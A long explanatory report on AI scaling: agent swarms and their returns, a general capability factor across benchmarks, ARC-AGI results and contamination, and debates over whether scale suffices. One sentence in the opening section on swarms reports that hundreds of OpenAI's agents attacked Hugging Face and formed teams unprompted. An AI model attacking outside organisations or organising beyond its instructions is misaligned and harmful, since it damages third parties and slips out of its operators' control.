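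A large group of agents can help by dividing the work or by making many attempts. Suppose each agent has one chance in 5,000 of finding the crucial idea. If the attempts were independent, 10,000 agents would find it with probability 1 − (4,999/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real probability would be lower. Making many attempts also requires a way to recognise the successful one. A proof checker can do that in mathematics, but a company has no comparable way to choose among 10,000 marketing plans.

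Running more agents did not by itself make them cooperate well. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI's Noam Brown says that earlier reasoning models had been trained to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching goals together. In July 2026, hundreds of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and organised themselves into teams without being told to. This ability is broad and worrying, but developers had trained for it.

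Brown attributes less than 10% of the Navier–Stokes result to the swarm and the rest to the strength of the underlying model, and said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI does not know whether they would have, because it has not paid for the comparison. The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, Live Science, September 2026).

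Economists often model a team's output as proportional to nᵏ, where n is the number of workers. When k is below 1, doubling the number of workers less than doubles the output. Ord estimates k at between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. If that range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents would have worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would have needed between one and six years, and 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days, compared with the less than four days that 10,000 agents took. This assumes that one agent could eventually have solved the problem, which is the main point in dispute.

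Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents add speed but little intelligence. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power k, doubling it takes four times as many agents when k is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many when k is 0.1. Naam thinks that returns on the hardest problems are worse still and may level off completely. He cites OpenAI's own research, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which would make k about 0.1. However, experiments also need scarce chips, so the figure may reflect the supply of hardware more than the agents. Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume far better returns. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

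Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 mostly support Naam's view. Understanding AI reports that the largest gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

It is less clear whether a team can do something a single agent cannot. Researchers at Stanford compared one agent with five kinds of team on two reasoning tests, giving the single agent and each team the same amount of compute. The single agent almost always did at least as well, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The researchers think each handover between agents loses information. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted or the underlying models were weak. But the study used short text problems and older models that had not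 been trained to cooperate.

In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley reported that teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain longer tasks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. One task was completed only by a team. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. A likely reason is that each agent in a team can keep its own part of the work in memory, while a single agent eventually has to discard or summarise what it has read.

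Another reply to Naam is that speed can lead to greater ability. A swarm that runs experiments on how to improve AI does not make its own members smarter, but it may help make the next model smarter. Brown does not expect such swarms to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, but does not rule out a threefold speedup. Some people who use many agents at work are much more enthusiastic. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes a system that runs from two to more than 100 copies of Claude on one machine, and calls the change as large as the arrival of AI programming itself. The piece was written by a consultant to an investment fund with a large stake in Anthropic, and it does not measure the system's output.

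The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, is unsure how much the argument matters while the underlying models are improving steadily. If Brown is right about the Navier–Stokes proof, it was also mostly due to better models. To test this, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with one, 100 and 1,000 agents, letting each group use as much total computation as the original 10,000 agents.

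## How general the capability is

Language models that do well at mathematics usually also do well at programming, answering science questions and acting as agents. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people's test scores and proposed that a single general intelligence explained it. Researchers who apply methods derived from Spearman's to language models usually find one strong common factor, but they disagree about its cause.

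### Extracting a common factor

Suppose researchers give many models three tests, in mathematics, programming and history, and the scores on every pair of tests correlate at 0.8. They rescale each test's scores to have a variance of 1 across the models, so the three tests have a total variance of 3.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Because the three correlations are equal, the best weights are equal too, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the sum is:

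(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The 3 × 1 comes from the tests' own variances, and the 6 × 0.8 comes from the three pairs, each counted twice. This component explains 2.6 of the total variance of 3, or 87%. The other two explain less than 7% each. If the tests had been unrelated, no component would have explained more than a third.

Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variance that the tests share, which in this example is 80%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) prefers it because a principal component also includes noise from individual tests. Researchers then have to decide how many factors are real. They commonly generate random data of the same shape and keep only factors larger than nearly all the random ones. Other rules are less strict, and one of them selected four factors on the paper's data, although the extra ones explained very little.

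### One factor across many models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the benchmark scores of about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first principal component of the scores explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Within a family of models, such as Llama 2, the components rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. The same amount of compute produced different levels of ability in different families.

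Other studies also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks, and cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac that found 66%. In human test batteries, the dominant factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%. But Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in language models. The largest, which they called comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Size would then account for about half the variation in that factor.

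The *Epoch Capabilities Index* expresses the common factor as a single number for each model. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks by placing each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two, rising roughly in a straight line and flattening near the top and bottom. This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary because Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that ten points near the bottom of such a scale need not be the same improvement as ten near the top.

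Epoch AI also found that benchmarks rank models similarly even when they test different things. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

### Whether a single ability explains the factor

Test scores can rise together even when no single ability underlies them. Suppose mathematics, programming and history need entirely separate skills, so that work on one never helps with another. Developers differ in how much they spend, and each divides its spending across all three. A model's score on each test is then the sum of a term for its developer's overall spending and an independent term for that test. If the spending term has a variance of 4 and each independent term a variance of 1, spending accounts for four-fifths of the variance on every test, and any two tests correlate at 0.8. In the analysis, one component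 would again explain 87% of the variance.

Release dates can have the same effect, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still a strong factor, but other things could also contribute to it. Models released in the same month differ in budget, and their developers train on overlapping data and prepare for the same well-known tests.

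Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers have to improve each ability separately. The first principal component of the benchmark scores explained about half the variance. The second was high for models that did well as agents but badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this second component were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on programming agents. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because the investment in agents did not make those models exceptional at mathematics. However, the second component was barely distinguishable from noise.

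Within a model family, scores on different tests rise together as the models get larger, which is harder to explain by separate work on each test. A developer typically trains all the sizes on similar text with the same method and does no extra work for each test. But a larger model that simply learns more of everything in a broad collection of text would produce the same pattern. A more direct check is to test models on tasks that nobody has prepared them for.

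### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed ARC-AGI for this purpose in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as letting every object fall to the bottom, and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the tasks used for official scores are private. People average about 30 seconds per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

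The winner of a 2020 ARC competition solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models made little progress, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% for roughly $20 per task, and 88% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included public ARC tasks in o3's training, but the main change was reasoning before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that pretrained models without reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. Progress by language models on this test therefore came from a new way of using computation rather than from scaling a fixed method.

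ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per task. More than 400 untrained people helped test that every task was solvable. The best entry in that year's competition, built on a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 24% at about $0.20 per task. The 2026 results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. In ARC Prize's published results, the leading commercial models now score between 91% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, and all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

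Training may explain part of this. A program can check the answers, so a developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them and learn from the correct solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each number code, although neither ARC nor the colours appeared in the prompt.

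Very small models can also do well on ARC-AGI-1 after specialised training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, over 13,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Its developers trained it only on ARC data, in about four hours on one chip. It solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test but only 17% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't show that a model is large or that it can do anything else.

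### ARC-AGI-3

The newest version, released in March 2026, has 135 small games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This is the basis for the frequent claim that people can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all.

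Scores depend on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a moves, it scores (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. The baseline is roughly the median for people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more. A model can therefore have some partial success and still score very low.

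No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch. The table lists later scores in order of release. Its figures come from ARC Prize, Faisal and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
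| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses the provider's own software to keep the model's full reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it gets too long. Similar software got GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38%, so Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the software for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result. Chollet accepts such setups as fair if they are general-purpose and open to all customers, but rejects software that contains knowledge of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation had tried a hand-built harness of the latter kind with Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another.

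ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of 55 games, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. More reasoning made the standard runs cheaper and raised their scores. At medium effort, Astra scored only 38.6% and the run cost $48,090, because Astra needed more moves. In the best setup, it took fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, though ARC Prize revised five of its figures for Astra within days.

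Models reached the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after its release. The private games differ deliberately from the public ones, so memorised solutions can't explain the result. Developers may still have trained models on many games of this type. According to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, ARC Prize itself says that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence, and it plans a fourth version for early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

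### Leaked and altered questions

A private test can help show whether developers prepared for a publicly known one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares ARC-AGI-3 with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on games of that type, though the test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

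Earlier studies tested models on new versions of well-known problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned about 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new set. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions. The strongest models showed almost no gap.

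Irrelevant details and small changes to a problem can also lower accuracy. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant remark to similar questions, such as that some of the fruit being counted was smaller than average. Many models subtracted the small fruit. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost about 17 points. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues made small changes to hard problems so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points, but hardly any when the changes left the method intact. Some of the 16-point loss may be because the altered problems were harder.

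These models could therefore do more than repeat answers, but they relied on familiar methods where a careful person would have noticed the difference. The size of the gaps is out of date, since all these models are from early 2025 or before, but Witness suggests that the problem has not disappeared.

### Breadth compared with human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* gives the most detailed comparison with the range of human abilities. Each of its ten domains is worth ten points.

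| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning on new problems improved most, although GPT-5 still scored zero on one of its tests, which involves working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback alone. Both models scored the same on retrieval, with four of the six points for producing ideas and words from memory and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts. The mathematics tests cover school subjects up to calculus, so GPT-5's full marks are little evidence that it can do research mathematics. There seem to be no published scores for any 2026 model.

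Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would get nine points from those two domains, although someone who could not remember anything new would struggle with most jobs. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. That would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, which hides the progress between them. A total is useful for tracking breadth over time, but the lowest scores are a better guide to whether a system could replace a person.

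### Learning after training

The score for storing memories is zero because developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters before release. A user's correction becomes part of the text the model is reading, but it doesn't affect the next conversation unless other software saves it. Hendrycks and colleagues test memory storage by asking for something from an earlier session, such as the ending of a story or a new format for a balance sheet. Many products now save notes or search old conversations. Reynolds regards these features, and the very long texts that models can now read, as ways to fake lasting memory.

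ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over a shorter period, because later levels build on what the player discovered in earlier ones. The best models of late 2026 learn as efficiently as people by this measure. Their scores depend heavily on how much they retain, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points lower when it has only its own notes. However, what it learns in one game does not improve its play in the next.

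Some ARC competitors do adjust a model's parameters after its main training. In 2024, the best entry trained briefly on the examples in the test tasks before answering and scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Doing this for months on a stream of unrelated tasks is much harder, because training on new material can damage old abilities. In one of the experiments on images and text, a final training stage that used only captions nearly doubled a model's loss on ordinary text. To measure the gap properly, researchers could give a model the same job for several weeks and compare its progress with that of a new employee.

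### Whether the unevenness has shrunk

Current models are still very uneven. In October and November 2026, two of the cheaper ones had these scores in ARC Prize's results:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The scoring rule exaggerates the drop, and the two models may not have had the software that saves their reasoning between moves. Even so, their skill at grid puzzles did not transfer well to games made from similar grids. The most capable models have closed this gap, but agents still did far better at some of OpenAI's own research tasks than at others.

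Whether the unevenness is shrinking depends on the measure. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the number of domains with a score of zero fell from four to one. The standard deviation across the ten domains rose slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.1, because mathematics and reading reached the maximum score while memory storage stayed the same. But the average score doubled, so the spread relative to the average nearly halved.

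Krakauer sees models becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released in the following six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group contains only four models. By then the best models were also close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, so the remaining differences in their scores were mostly noise, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks. When all the models are analysed together, the first component still explains more than 90% of the variance.

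None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, since GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 probably came mostly from later stages of training. Models' abilities have broadened as companies have spent more on them, but long-term memory storage, the domain that depends most on changing how models learn, had not improved at all by GPT-5.

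## The arguments over whether scale is enough

Both sides can cite this record. People who think scale is enough argue mostly from history, while their critics point mostly to what models still can't do. Several of these critics have founded companies to build something different.

### The record of general methods

The historical argument comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) notes that computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers plan as if the supply were fixed. They improve their systems by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first but later holds the systems back, until a simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes them.

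In 1997, a computer using deep search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that general methods, above all search and learning, win in the long run because they keep improving as computation grows.

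Many people take this as a reason to expect general intelligence from larger language models. But the history shows only that general methods beat specialised ones, not that any particular general method is enough to produce general intelligence. The winning method also kept changing. The 1997 chess program's approach would probably not have won at Go with faster chips alone, because Go programs had to learn from playing against themselves as well as search. The statistical methods that first won in speech recognition later lost to deep learning.

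The argument from trends has a similar weakness. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) wrote *Will scaling work?* as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The believer says that performance has improved steadily while compute grew by eight orders of magnitude, and expects the same from the next eight. No law of physics requires this trend to continue, but none required Moore's law to continue either, and engineers kept it going for decades.

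The comparison with Moore's law also supports the sceptic's case, because the law held only as long as engineers kept inventing new ways to make chips. The believer thinks the world could scale up GPT-4 10,000-fold for less than 1% of its economic output. That covers four of the eight orders of magnitude. Better chips and methods would have to supply the other four, so even the believer is defending the open-method reading of "scale alone".

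### Whether perfect prediction requires understanding

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen gives a more detailed version of the argument that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning how often each letter occurs cuts this to about 5 bits, and learning words cuts it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, whole sentences start to make sense. People need roughly 0.7 bits, by the estimate Gwern uses.

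Most early gains in predicting text are easy, but the remaining ones are hard. Always choosing the right pronoun for a character called Janelle, rather than guessing between "he" and "she", improves a model's predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or where an argument is going, improves them even less. Gwern therefore expects reasoning to appear with the last small improvements. A model that predicted every text as well as a person could, including exam answers and conversations, would have to understand what the person understands.

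Gwern at first found this argument logically impeccable but unconvincing. Gwern thought the necessary training might take more text than exists, or that models might spend all their capacity on surface facts. GPT-3's success changed Gwern's mind.

Later measurements make the 0.7 threshold hard to take literally. DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 0.67 bits per byte on web pages in 2022, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Web pages contain a lot of repeated material, so the comparison with people is loose. Gwern's condition is also stricter than a low average because it covers every text. But a model that met the strict condition could by definition do any job that consists of writing, so the condition is little help in predicting whether real training will produce one.

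Patel's sceptic replies that having a compressed description of the world is different from being able to produce one. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and learning the theory does not give other people that ability. A language model's training procedure does the compressing, and the model might be only the result. This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because models have since found proofs for open problems. But they did so after reinforcement learning, so their success does not show that prediction alone was enough.

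Gwern also asked in 2020 whether laboratories would soon build multimodal models 100 times the size of GPT-3, train them on 100 times the data, and use them in agents that learn thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning. An editor's note from October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." Xiaomi came close to the data figure by training on 90 times as many tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3, but models whose sizes are public remain far below the size figure. Kimi K3 stores only 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3. When Gwern looked back in 2022, the scaling curves had not bent, and the recent losses of OpenAI's models show that they still have not flattened.

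### What laboratory leaders have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in 2023 that a shortage of data would probably not stop progress, because there were many other sources and many ways to generate more. He declined to give details. Researchers at the large laboratories were equally confident that models could learn from their own attempts, but they also would not explain why.

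Patel's sceptic answered that such people had an emotional or financial interest in the outcome, and that no one had shown that reinforcement learning increases a model's underlying abilities. Amodei's guess about data has been right so far, but the sceptic's point about reinforcement learning is still in dispute.

The sceptic's forecasts have done badly. One was that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ operations and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a billionth of that number, and AI agents have since solved a Millennium Prize problem. The sceptic also cited GPT-4's score of 1.7% on the software test SWE-bench, but within about 14 months o3-mini could solve most of the problems in a checked subset of the test.

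The 10³⁵ estimate assumed that developers would keep scaling the method of 2023, but they instead trained models to reason before answering. The estimate was therefore wrong about when the ability would arrive, though it might still be roughly right about how much compute the old method would have needed.

Some AI leaders now say openly that they expect a new method. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that researchers will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus reads this as an admission that scaling has failed, but the quotation does not go that far. Altman could expect a better architecture and still think the present one would reach general capability more slowly.

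### LeCun on the physical world

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, says that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) sets out the argument that an intelligent agent needs a model of how the world works to predict the results of its actions before taking them. On this view, language models learn to predict words, and no amount of text can give them the experience of acting and seeing what happens.

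LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. While a generative model has to predict every word or pixel, a JEPA network compresses its input into a more abstract description and predicts only that, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to extend this approach to planning in general, though planning with such models has so far worked only for fairly short and specific tasks.

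Driving shows how large the gap in learning efficiency between people and machines can be. Florida requires learners to drive for 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because a learner has already spent 15 years watching the world, and Waymo's cars could drive long before they reached that total. It also poses a problem for LeCun's argument, because Waymo's system isn't a language model and does learn from acting in the world, yet it still needs vastly more practice than a teenager. Inefficient learning seems to be a problem of deep learning in general, so replacing text with experience may not fix it.

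Language models also do better in simulated worlds than LeCun's argument would suggest. SIMA 2, built on a version of Gemini, transferred some of its skill to games it had never played. But in early 2026 leading models still did badly on visual tasks that adults find trivial, as LeCun would expect. No one has yet built a JEPA system with anything like the range of a language model, so LeCun's case for that alternative is untested.

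### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, did much to establish scaling and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies all followed pretraining because it reliably turned money into better models. But the data are finite, and the models are already so large that he does not believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He therefore says the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

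Sutskever's main premise is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Companies train models like the first student, building reinforcement learning tasks for each skill they want, often with public benchmarks in mind. The models then do far better on tests than at work. For example, a model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

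One reply is that evolution gives people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Because people learn those quickly too, he concludes that they must have a better way of learning than models do. This doesn't quite follow, because mathematics could draw on much older abilities to handle space, quantity and language. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make part of the gap a matter of scale.

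Sutskever predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but he did not say when. A year later they have not petered out, as recent falls in pretraining loss show, though he did expect improvement to continue for a while. His claim about an age of research has more support, since Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. His complaint about generalisation also has some support from Cheng and colleagues, who found that practice in mathematics did not reliably improve other abilities.

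### Sutton on learning from experience

Many supporters of scaling cite *The Bitter Lesson*, but its author, Richard Sutton, is now among the critics. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he argues that an intelligent system must have a goal and must learn from the world whether its actions achieve it. He says a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but it gets no feedback during a conversation on whether it said the right thing, and a surprising reply does not change it. Sutton concludes that systems that learn from their own experience will eventually replace language models.

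Patel answers that reinforcement learning gives language models goals, such as finding a correct proof. Patel adds that imitation gives them a good starting point, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from success. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but says mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas an agent in the physical world has to discover what its actions do. Sutton sees no reason in principle why starting from imitation must fail, but says that in practice researchers who begin with human knowledge become attached to it and lose to those who don't.

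By 2026 Sutton had co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build such learners. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite stock of human writing. He considers synthetic data "a big mistake", since any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed adds that someone still has to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone on synthetic data to navigate by echoes, a company would first need experts to work out what the data should look like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them.

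The remark about synthetic data is too strong as a description of current practice. Rewording existing text improved Kimi K2's recall, and models now learn a great deal from problems and solutions that other models produce. Whether the remark will hold in the long run remains untested.

In the interview, Javed accepts pretraining and objects only that developers stop the learning afterwards. A few developers do continue it. The programming company Cursor has updated some of its models using data from users, but it pools many users' data and applies them in batches, because training on one person's corrections tends to overwrite what a model had already learned.

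Sutton believes this forgetting can be cured. The system would learn a separate learning rate for each parameter, so that most parameters barely change when a new example arrives. The network would also keep adding units with random parameters, because ordinary training gradually uses up its initial variety. Sutton and colleagues published a version of the second idea in *Nature*. Javed thinks developers could apply both ideas to large language models, but only by training a new model from scratch. If that worked, it would look more like an improvement to large pretrained models than a replacement for them.

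### Marcus on reliability and symbols

Marcus has argued since 2022 that larger models trained on more data would still be unreliable. *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (2025) repeats his list of expected failures: made-up facts, poor reasoning, and trouble with unusual cases and generalisation. He argues that a generally intelligent system would need to overcome all of these, so scaling cannot be enough. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, and to draw more on what psychologists know about human thought.

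The part of Marcus's argument about reasoning has held up worst, since systems built around language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Marcus could reply that a proof checker, a purely symbolic program, confirmed the most famous of these results, but a checker only rejects bad proofs, and the model still has to find a valid one. The part about reliability has held up much better. GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding made-up facts in the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, and agents still complete many long tasks only some of the time.

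Marcus's *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (2026) also counts recent disappointments at Meta and xAI as failed experiments. Meta's new model was good but not what Mark Zuckerberg had hoped for, and Elon Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around". These are poor tests of scaling. Most of xAI's founders had left, so bad management could explain its result just as well as a limit on scaling could, and other companies made large gains in the same year. The two cases do show that a huge budget is not enough, but few people had claimed that it was.

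### Narayanan and Kapoor on misread trends

In *AI scaling myths* (June 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that people misunderstand what research on scaling has shown, that developers may already be near the limit of high-quality training data, and that the market is pushing developers towards smaller models.

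Their warning about predictability was sound, since the fitted scaling laws forecast prediction error, not particular abilities. The push towards smaller models was also real and lasted through 2025. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, December 2024) cited news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had had trouble with their next models.

Larger models returned in 2026, and a shortage of text did not stop pretraining loss from falling. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay was subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when". But anyone who took the essay to mean that the end was near would have been wrong by at least two years.

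### Whether a new paradigm would take long

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI must be far away if, as critics of scaling say, it requires a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so by this rule the median wait for an equally important discovery is nine more years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so the median wait for something that big is 16 years.

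Under the usual formula behind the rule, if a years have passed since the last discovery, the chance of waiting more than r further years is a/(a + r). With a = 9, there is a 25% chance of waiting less than three years. With a = 16, there is a 25% chance of waiting less than about five years and four months. Alexander therefore gives a 25% chance that the necessary paradigm arrives within three to five years, about as soon as many people expect AGI without one.

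But the formula has a very long tail, with a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as the transformer and more than 48 for one as big as deep learning. The result depends even more on which past discovery we count from. Alexander's list also includes written reasoning, from 2024, and the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967. Counting from 2024 gives a 25% chance of an advance within eight months, while counting from 1967 gives the same chance within 20 years. To choose between these dates, we have to decide how big the missing idea is, and people already disagree about that.

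The law estimates the wait for any discovery of a given importance, but AGI may require a particular one. If the missing ability is learning without forgetting, it might be fairer to count from 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how badly neural networks forget. By that count, the chance of a solution reaches 25% only after another 12 years and 50% after another 37. If AGI needs two or three such discoveries, the wait could be longer.

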